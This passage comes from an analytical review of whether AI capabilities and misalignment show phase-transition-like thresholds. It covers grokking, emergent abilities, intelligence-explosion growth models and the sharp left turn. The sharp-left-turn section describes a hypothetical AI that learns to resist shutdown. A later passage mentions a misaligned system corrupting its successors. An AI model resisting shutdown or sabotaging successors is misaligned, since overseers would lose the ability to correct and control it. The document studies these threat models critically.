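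A student may be unable to find the answer even with enough examples to determine it. For the ordinary perceptron, the efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed succeeds only above 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, only the teacher's weights fit the examples, but the researchers knew of no efficient way to find them. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the problem outside a window of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight.

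Whether a network's performance jumps depends on its design. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that networks with continuously variable weights and smooth responses eventually improve gradually, while others can jump. Barbier and colleagues likewise saw only a smooth improvement in a perceptron with continuous weights. However, continuous weights don't rule out jumps in modern networks. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated a sudden drop in error for networks with an extra layer, whether or not the weights were continuous.

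Networks can lose an ability abruptly too. In the model of memory that John Hopfield based on disordered magnets, each neuron connects to every other, and the network recalls a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The equation Kinzel gives for recall is Weiss's equation plus a noise term that comes from the other stored patterns. A large network recalls patterns very well until it stores more than about 0.14 per neuron, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Above that, it settles into a state unrelated to any stored pattern.

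The perceptron's threshold passes all six tests. Theorists could calculate it before anyone trained a perceptron past it, mainly because they had themselves specified the teacher, the examples and the weights. They have no such specification for a language model that learns from a large part of the internet.

### Grokking

The best-studied abrupt change in more realistic networks is the fourth item on Steinhardt's list, the small networks that began to generalise long after they had memorised their examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of calculations. A common task is addition on a clock face with p hours. On a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2, and a 97-hour clock has 9,409 possible sums. The network sees some of the sums during training and soon gets them all right, but it does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on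 the unseen sums rises quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues also found that networks with fewer examples need more training to generalise.

To call an abrupt change in a neural network a phase transition, a researcher needs an order parameter that changes more sharply as the network, the data or the computing power grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the order parameter should not be test accuracy, since that is what needs explaining.

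In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) proposed a theory with such an order parameter. In one of their two models, the teacher's output depends on a single direction in the input, through a simple linear part and a harder cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a student neuron's weights and that direction. As in Landau's theory, the most likely overlaps lie at the bottom of valleys. With little data or a lot of noise, the only valley is at zero, and the neurons contain no sharp trace of the teacher.

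The control variable, u, combines the number of examples, the noise, the number of inputs and the number of neurons. When u reaches about 30.2, two more valleys appear near overlaps of +1 and −1, just as deep as the first. Some neurons move into them while the rest stay in the first, as droplets form in a vapour. For the team's starting settings, a u of 30.2 corresponds to a noise variance of about 0.18. The team trained 200 student networks at each of several sizes. The students began to learn the cubic part near that variance, and the change was sharper in larger networks.

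This is good evidence for a first-order transition in those networks, but it leaves out part of what people mean by grokking. The variables in the theory are data, noise and width, and the networks train until their statistics settle. The theory therefore explains why a network with more data ends up in a different state, but not why a single network takes so long to get there. It also uses an approximation that removes the gap between performance on training examples and new ones, which is how people recognise grokking.

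*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the delay in grokking. In its simplified model, the network stays stuck in a poor state until the randomness of training carries it over a barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) divided by the learning rate (the size of each step). If the wait is 100 times the model's basic time unit, doubling the batch size at the same learning rate should increase it to 10,000 times that unit. Other researchers can test this risky prediction on ordinary grokking tasks.

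In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the change sharpens with size. They used p, the number of hours on the clock, as the size of the system, and the fraction of sums used for training as the control variable. Their order parameter compares the five strongest patterns of variation inside the network with all the rest, so it is small when activity is spread over many patterns and large when a few dominate. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points under each condition, with 13 values of p in the first round and 6, up to 397, in the second.

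The change became steeper as p grew. At a true threshold, one statistic should take the same value for all sizes, and it did so at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first round and 0.42 in the second. The peak in variation between runs should keep growing with p at a true transition but level off at a crossover, and the data strongly favoured continued growth. However, Bi and colleagues compared continued growth with only one simple form of levelling off, and a p of 397 is far smaller than the number of atoms in a piece of nickel. They kept the network the same size throughout, so its capacity might become the limit at much larger p. They could not tell whether the transition was continuous or first-order, because the largest systems showed one sign of a first-order transition and lacked another.

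Other physical accounts of grokking conflict. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a measure of how training updates spread through the network rises through 1 as the network starts to generalise. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that a similar measure falls through 1, from 1.12 to 0.92. The two papers use different networks and tasks, but a theory of the transition should predict the direction of the change, as theories of magnetism do for a magnet's order parameter at the critical temperature.

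Grokking also depends heavily on the training set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, deliberately produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks where it normally appears. They trace it to a mismatch between how errors on training examples and errors on new examples vary with the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. A threshold measured in one training set-up may therefore move or disappear in another, as the herd immunity threshold does when people change their behaviour.

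### Emergent abilities in language models

The claims that attracted the most attention concern much larger systems. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a well-known example from a survey of this research, in which models added three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

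In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a test that gives no partial credit requires every token to be right. A steady improvement in the accuracy of each token can therefore look like a jump in the score. If each token is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a ten-token answer is right 11% of the time. That rises to 35% when the probability is 0.9 and to 90% when it is 0.99.

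The same reasoning accounts for most of the abruptness in the addition example. Suppose every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, which is a simplification because carrying makes the digits depend on one another.

| Parameters | Sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

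Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 13 between the last two, so the improvement does not speed up. Because the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one, even the jump in accuracy on whole sums could have been a gradual rise across the sizes in between.

As with condensation, how abrupt the change looks depends on what the observer plots. The jump in whole answers still matters, because someone who relies on a sum needs all the digits to be right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. An AI agent that has to complete 100 steps without a mistake succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. A small change in reliability can therefore determine whether the agent can do a whole job, including a dangerous one.

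If the cause changes smoothly, though, the jump is easier to predict. A model that gets half its tokens right will get about one in a thousand ten-token answers entirely right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. Its per-token accuracy is much more informative, and researchers can extrapolate that trend, as Fermi did with R²/A instead of the raw neutron count.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites experiments in which some sharp improvements persisted under a finer measure. It also describes research on the model's *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as a better control variable than the number of parameters. On some difficult tasks, a model stays at chance until its loss falls to a critical level. Knowing the critical loss for an ability helps to predict when a new model will gain it,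 but that figure is not available for an ability that no model has yet shown.

The best evidence for a real internal change comes from 2022 research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. A language model can use earlier text in its input to predict what comes next. One circuit that helps it do so, the *induction head*, finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Kendiukhov reports that the team followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, the benefit from earlier text rose abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information), just as induction heads formed. The circuit needs more than one layer because one part must pass information to another part in a later layer, but the team found the timing of the change by observing models go through it.

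### Phases, scale and internal structure

Krakauer and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that jumps in benchmark scores are like phase transitions. First, it is not clear that the abilities of language models have distinct phases. Second, the horizontal axis of the graphs, usually labelled "scale", represents something much more complicated than a temperature, because the amount and content of the text and millions or billions of weights all change. Third, a jump in accuracy does not show that the network has reorganised itself internally.

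The second objection is that parameter count fails the first test. Two models of the same size may have had very different training, so size does not reliably rank models by ability. Pre-training loss is a better measure, but it still reduces very different kinds of knowledge to one number.

Their third objection is that a language model may gain a new ability without any new internal organisation. Atoms in a crystal are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so any new order must come from their interactions, but a language model has separately adjusted weights and takes in a vast amount of structure from human writing, which may be the source of the ability. They also point out that a program can start working suddenly when someone adds its last missing piece. To call an ability emergent, they want evidence of a simpler internal description that explains it. They find some in unpublished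 work by Guth and Ménard, in which the statistics of an image network's weights change form at the same point as its performance changes. Induction heads also partly meet this requirement.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view, that these abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. He argues that they arise from many simple parts interacting in a non-linear way and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. To show how sensitive networks are, he cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. But this kind of sensitivity makes the details of any one run hard to predict whether or not there is a threshold. Weather, for example, is also very sensitive to its starting conditions, but it changes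 from day to day without a phase transition.

The table applies the six tests to the main claims. As before, the entries are judgements.

| Claim | 1. Control variable | 2. What changes | 3. Mechanism | 4. Location or bound | 5. What carries over | 6. Possible refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons with ±1 weights can generalise perfectly above 1.249 examples per weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
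| Rubin and colleagues' networks pick up the teacher's direction at a critical u | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Clock addition has a threshold in the fraction of sums used for training | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Induction heads bring a sudden gain from earlier text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Larger language models suddenly gain new abilities | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

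Only the last of these claims is about what much larger models will do, and it fails the mechanism test. It could still be true of particular abilities. A claim in 1910 that mercury loses its resistance at 4.2 K would have failed the same test, but it would have been true.

### Order parameters for a model's behaviour

None of these results is about alignment. To look for thresholds in a model's behavior, a researcher first has to decide what to measure. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the remark that choosing this quantity, called an order parameter, is "considered an art". The paper's method automatically detects abrupt changes in the distribution of a model's outputs, which can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. But finding that the outputs change quickly at some setting does not show that the change is harmful, or that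 it would become sharper in a larger model.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and tracked the words it produced. Several statistics changed together when fragments gave way to real words, although the usual training curves showed nothing unusual. Here too, the change could be a gradual crossover rather than a sharp transition, because they trained only one model of one size.

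Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, come closer to alignment. They derive a condition for when a chatbot's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. A language model represents text internally as *vectors*, long lists of numbers that one can treat as arrows. Johnson and Huo average the vectors for the conversation so far (C), for six sample phrases of desirable output (B) and for six of undesirable output (D). They then calculate:

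x = C·(D − B)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, which gives a large total when the arrows are long and point the same way. If x is positive, the conversation matches the undesirable phrases better, and the theory predicts undesirable output at once. If x is negative, the theory predicts desirable output first, and each desirable sentence makes the conversation more like B. The output eventually becomes undesirable if B matches D better than it matches itself, which can happen when D is the longer arrow, and otherwise stays desirable.

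Johnson and Huo tested this on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?". The formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases; guessing would get about half right. These were older models without the safety training that companies give their chatbots, and only one had more than 410 million parameters. An undesirable answer could also be a factual error, which is weak evidence about a model's aims.

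The evidence from widely used chatbots is less direct. In 207,443 replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm, the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the best predictor of an undesirable reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7. Conversation length made almost no difference. The theory predicts this pattern, but the analysis relied on message labels and did not measure the vectors inside the chatbots.

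The formula specifies a mechanism, a measurable quantity and results that would refute it, so it does well on the tests as a claim about conversations. Its control variable, however, is the content of the conversation, and the claim that alignment fails in more capable systems needs a control variable that tracks capability. Johnson and Huo did vary model size about a hundredfold, but they found that the same formula held throughout, which they present as a strength.

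## The claim that self-improving AI has a critical point

One well-known threshold claim about AI does have a control variable connected with capability, which is the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which would design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*.

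### The analogy with the Chicago pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with the Chicago pile in a 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He pointed out that the pile behaved very differently at a k of 0.9994 than at 1.0006. Anyone who had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have put the university in danger. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because one fission is much like the next, while a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he thought one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average, and this average would be the AI's k.

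Readers objected in the comments that Fermi had a detailed model and a precise prediction, and that Yudkowsky had offered neither. He took up the problem in a longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which interprets k as the return an AI gets when it uses its abilities to improve those abilities. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react. If k is far above 1, an AI rewrites its own software and soon becomes far more capable than people. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, and he accepts that nobody can calculate an AI's k as Fermi calculated the pile's.

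*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Fermi's group was safe, despite working in the middle of a city with few of the safety measures a modern regulator would demand, because it understood the chain reaction, including the delayed neutrons that kept it slow. It says that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. It also concedes that Fermi could have been wrong about some effect that appears only at high power. Xenon at the Hanford reactor was such an effect, though it happened to weaken the reaction.

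That is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that AI has a critical point. The supplement's argument for one is an imaginary dialogue about people who stack warm bricks without knowing where the heat comes from. One character argues that the bricks must be reinforcing each other's heat, and that mathematical models of such processes all have a threshold. Real piles don't support the second claim. A pile whose materials absorb too many neutrons has no critical size, even though it still multiplies neutrons to some extent.

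The analogy also invites a confusion that Grace (2015) set out to correct in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful. This jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with no alternative in between. It had little to do with how suddenly a single pile becomes critical, since older explosives relied on chain reactions too. People who remember the jump may mistakenly take the pile as evidence that AI will arrive just as abruptly.

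Another difference is that a pile has two variables, while the simplest models of self-improvement have one. In a pile, the fuel determines k and the neutrons multiply, so with too little fuel the reaction dies away however many neutrons someone adds. In a simple model of self-improvement, the AI's ability both grows and drives the growth. The idea of a critical level of intelligence therefore doesn't carry over from the pile, and a claim that one exists needs a model of how research responds to more researchers.

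### The condition for accelerating growth

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let S be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, or *compute*. Its growth rate, g, depends on the amount of research labour, E:

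g = E^λ / S^β

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same labour, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. In suitable units, the growth rate becomes:

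g = S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The table shows one case with r above 1 and one with r below 1, assuming in both that the first doubling of S takes six months.

| Doublings of S | Total time if λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 (r = 1.4) | Total time if λ = 0.7, β = 0.9 (r = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 3.6 years | 50 years |

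When r is 1.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and S would become infinite after 3.9 years, so the formula must fail before then. When r is 0.78, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, but software still improves a thousandfold in ten years. An r below 1 is therefore much less reassuring than a k below 1.

This formula has no threshold level of S. If r is above 1, growth accelerates from the start. The number r therefore resembles the k of an infinitely large pile, which determines whether a given mixture of materials has a critical size at all. The share of research that AI does corresponds to the size of the pile. If the number of human researchers is fixed and AI labour can replace theirs, growth slows until AI supplies a fraction 1/r of all research labour, then speeds up. This turning point is 71% if r is 1.4 and 93% if r is 1.07, and there is no turning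 point if r is below 1.

The growth rate passes through this minimum smoothly, so an observer would see no jump. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reports that some analysts regard full automation of AI research as a "critical threshold". The paper's argument does not rely on a sudden jump in capabilities.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. Chan and colleagues average three sets of estimates and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so their r is almost the same as in the middle column above. They find that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, it would take about 31 months. Their λ is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of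 progress.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds a quantity from nuclear physics, the *generation time*, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. If this time can't fall below some minimum, the number of trips in a year is limited, and S can't become infinite in a finite time, although it can still grow faster than any exponential. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Slow training could therefore limit the speed of an intelligence explosion without preventing one, as delayed neutrons limit the speed of a chain reaction just above k = 1.

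### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency improved with how fast research effort grew. If effort doubled while efficiency quadrupled, r would be 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. The others come from Forethought, Davidson and Houlden, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and Erdil and colleagues, whose work Epoch AI summarises in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

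| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

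Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to represent research effort in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on extra chips, which would make r look too high. But most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

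Tadepalli's deeper objection is that the simple model treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. His own model separates *efficiency*, how much work AI gets from each unit of compute, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

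Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. Both held in 0% of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

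### Whether compute would hold progress back

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest that a 1% increase in compute raises research input by about two-thirds of a percent, while a 1% increase in labour raises it by one-third of a percent. If that is right and the supply of chips is fixed, automated researchers add only labour, and r falls to a third of its original value. This lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

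Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour replaces compute easily. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found that labour hardly replaces compute at all.

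Forethought replies to the compute objection that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. This works if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. Developers also use the better algorithms to make those models more powerful, so the tests become more demanding as fast as the algorithms improve. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some innovations depend on scale. It calls the evidence for a compute bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

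Even with unlimited compute, researchers could not all work at once, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could delay an explosion even after research is fully automated.

### How much AI research AI does

The share of research that AI does has risen quickly. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That 26% isn't directly comparable with a turning point such as 71%, because Anthropic weights each kind of work by the staff time spent on it, which doesn't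 measure how much research labour AI adds.

AI that chooses experiments well can get more research out of a fixed amount of compute, because fewer experiments lead nowhere. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at judging which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

This judgement may vary between fields, though. *TASTE*, a benchmark on Anthropic's alignment blog, asks which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer, and models did worse than people on it. One reader questioned the comparison because the researchers had discussed and revised their judgements, which the models had no chance to do.

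Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. They base this conclusion on a July 2026 paper by nine economists, two of whom introduced it in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### The six tests

The table compares the original analogy with the modern claim. As before, the entries are judgements.

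| Claim | 1. Control variable | 2. What changes | 3. Mechanism | 4. Location or bound | 5. What carries over | 6. Possible refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI can go critical, as a pile does (2008) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Software growth will accelerate once AI does the research | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The modern claim, that a growth rate will stop falling and start to rise, is much better grounded. It would be wrong if progress slowed after full automation with the chips held fixed. To test it before then, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and checking how well ideas that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

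The claim is weakest on its mechanism and on whether its economic model applies to AI. The feedback is real, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to cross the critical point. Economists developed the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Applying it to AI assumes that λ and β will stay the same when research labour grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

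The closest precedent is nuclear physics in early 1941, when physicists understood the threshold at k = 1 but did not know whether uranium and graphite could reach it. Fermi's small test piles settled that question because they measured k to within a few thousandths. The estimates of r are far less precise, so they justify taking an intelligence explosion seriously but do not show that one will happen.

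A growth threshold also doesn't by itself imply anything about alignment. S measures how good the software is, and no term in the formula represents what the software is trying to do. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in 2013 that whether a powerful AI is good or bad depends strictly on its goals. Rapid growth could still make misalignment harder to correct. Chan and colleagues warn that people would have less time and less involvement in the research, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it builds. But this doesn't establish whether misalignment would appear as AI became more capable. Soares's sharp left turn is a claim about that question, and he says the turn doesn't require self-improvement.

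## The sharp left turn and the evolution of human intelligence

Soares introduced the sharp left turn in a 2022 post about what he considers the central technical problem of alignment. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far enough beyond its training for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, which would make it a threat to the whole world. He expects its alignment to fail at about the same time. He does not think the problem is unusually hard by the standards of science, but he is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on it.

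### The argument

Soares's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point, an AI's capabilities will generalise far beyond its training.
2. Many different training tasks push an AI towards the same general skills.
3. Nothing pushes its goals towards the intended ones with similar strength.
4. Therefore, alignment that held before this point will fail after it.

The premise about general skills rests on Soares's view that they are general because a simple logical structure lies behind the methods of accurate and useful thinking. The laws of arithmetic lie behind countless facts about sharing out apples in much the same way. He compares this structure to a well that AI systems slide into from many starting points. But the structure has a "free parameter", which is the AI's goal. An AI can plan equally well for many ends, so becoming better at planning does not correct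 its goals.

He illustrates the conclusion with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in many games and simulations. They teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, so they decide that alignment is easy. Then the AI's capabilities start to generalise. Its training against errors in reasoning carries over to new situations, but its training to accept being shut down does not.

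According to Soares, this difference arises because an AI that can plan will work out that it can achieve very little once someone switches it off. A trained habit of accepting shutdown therefore conflicts with almost any goal it might have.

That step assumes that the goals are already somewhat wrong. An AI with exactly the intended goals would have a similar reason to protect them, because a later version with different goals would serve them less well. However, the goals an AI had in training can cause trouble without changing if the AI discovers, once it has more options, that the best way to satisfy them was never what its developers wanted.

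### Contraception as a precedent

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves in later generations, but it did not make our ancestors aim at this. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which led to surviving children in the conditions of the time. Once humans could reason about almost anything, they could in principle have started to eat and have sex to spread their genes, but instead they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

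He also uses this history as evidence that capabilities can jump. Humans can now fly much faster and higher than other animals, with much heavier cargo, and they reached the Moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human abilities had a cause particular to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while its genes pass to the next generation. Human culture prevented much of this loss. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through evolution alone. This estimate counts one adjustment in a brain as equal to one step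 of evolution, so it shows only that the effect could be enormous.

AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution spread its resources over billions of short-lived learners. Developers train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that they use far more computing power each time. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used 11% as much as the latest, so reusing their training perfectly would not produce a jump like the one humans made.

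Pope also rejects the precedent for alignment, because the brains of people today have learned in the modern world from birth. Comparing ancient and modern people therefore compares two separate training runs, rather than one already trained system moved to a new environment. Barnett and colleagues add that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts all of a neural network's weights directly. They prefer to compare training with a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

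S.K., a pseudonymous writer who annotated their essay section by section, objects that this kind of upbringing has been much less successful at preventing sex outside marriage. The two examples are compatible if teaching works well when no strong drive opposes it. The question for AI would then be whether training creates such drives, which we can't determine from either example.

### Byrnes's review

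Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's explanation of the human jump is incomplete. Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, says open-ended progress has three ingredients: people generate ideas and pass them on, select the good ones, and keep building on those. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. Pope concentrates on passing ideas on, which language models already do well because they learn from human writing.

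When Byrnes wrote, publicly available models could do little selecting and building without human help. A model might detect a mistake during a conversation, but this did not permanently change the model. This loss of what was learned resembles the one Pope describes in animals, so a version of his mechanism could apply to AI if developers found a way to preserve what their models learn. The jump would probably be smaller than the human one, because models start with much of human culture.

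Byrnes noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, but AI systems have since solved some open problems in mathematics. AI can clearly generate and select new ideas in that field, but these results do not show whether it can keep building on its own ideas for years, or do so in fields where answers are hard to check.

Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to pass on their genes as successfully as they can. She gives them sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tests them in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. People's brains have hardly changed, but their inventions have given them choices that didn't exist when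 Ev ran her tests.

Ev resembles an AI company more than evolution does. An AI company also chooses a system's training signals, tests the system and then lets it act. The main difference is that Ev did not watch what happened next, whereas developers can supervise, inspect and retrain an AI.

Byrnes also takes seriously the opposite view, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he strongly opposes making one. An AI that learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do.

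In his view, the disagreement depends largely on how much the AI does without people. If people follow and respond to each discovery, they can correct the AI as its options change. But if it makes thousands of discoveries without them, its motivation has to survive repeated changes in its options and even in its concepts. He leans towards pessimism, but is far from certain.

### One case, known only afterwards

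A single case can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often that thing happens. Human evolution is especially weak evidence because only a species that has made such a jump can ask how common these jumps are. Its members would find one jump in their own past whether such jumps are almost inevitable or extremely rare.

The cause is also hard to identify. Humans had roughly their present brains 100,000 years ago, so most of the growth in their power since then came from accumulated knowledge. This supports Pope's emphasis on culture. But culture may have needed a certain kind of brain before it could accumulate, which is closer to Soares's view. Nobody can test this by rerunning human history with the same brains and no culture. Pope's claim that nothing about the human jump remains to be explained therefore goes beyond the evidence.

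People even disagree about whether alignment failed in the human case. Most countries have birth rates well below the level that keeps a population steady, and hardly anyone would spend their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Yet there are more than eight billion people, and Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as arguing that humans still serve evolution's "goal" fairly well. The dispute is hard to settle because evolution, unlike AI developers, had no intentions that we could compare with the result.

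One useful lesson from the story of Ev is that she could have seen the weakness in her design before conditions changed, though more in people's motives than in their behaviour. Byrnes mentions that some forms of contraception and some mind-altering drugs already existed in her test environment. If Ev had only counted children, her design would have looked like a success, but asking people why they ate or had sex would have shown her that they weren't doing it to spread their genes, since nobody had heard of genes.

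### Which parts need a sharp change

Most of the sharp left turn argument does not depend on a sudden jump, despite the word "sharp". In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) divided the argument into separate claims and marked some as optional. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on their wording.

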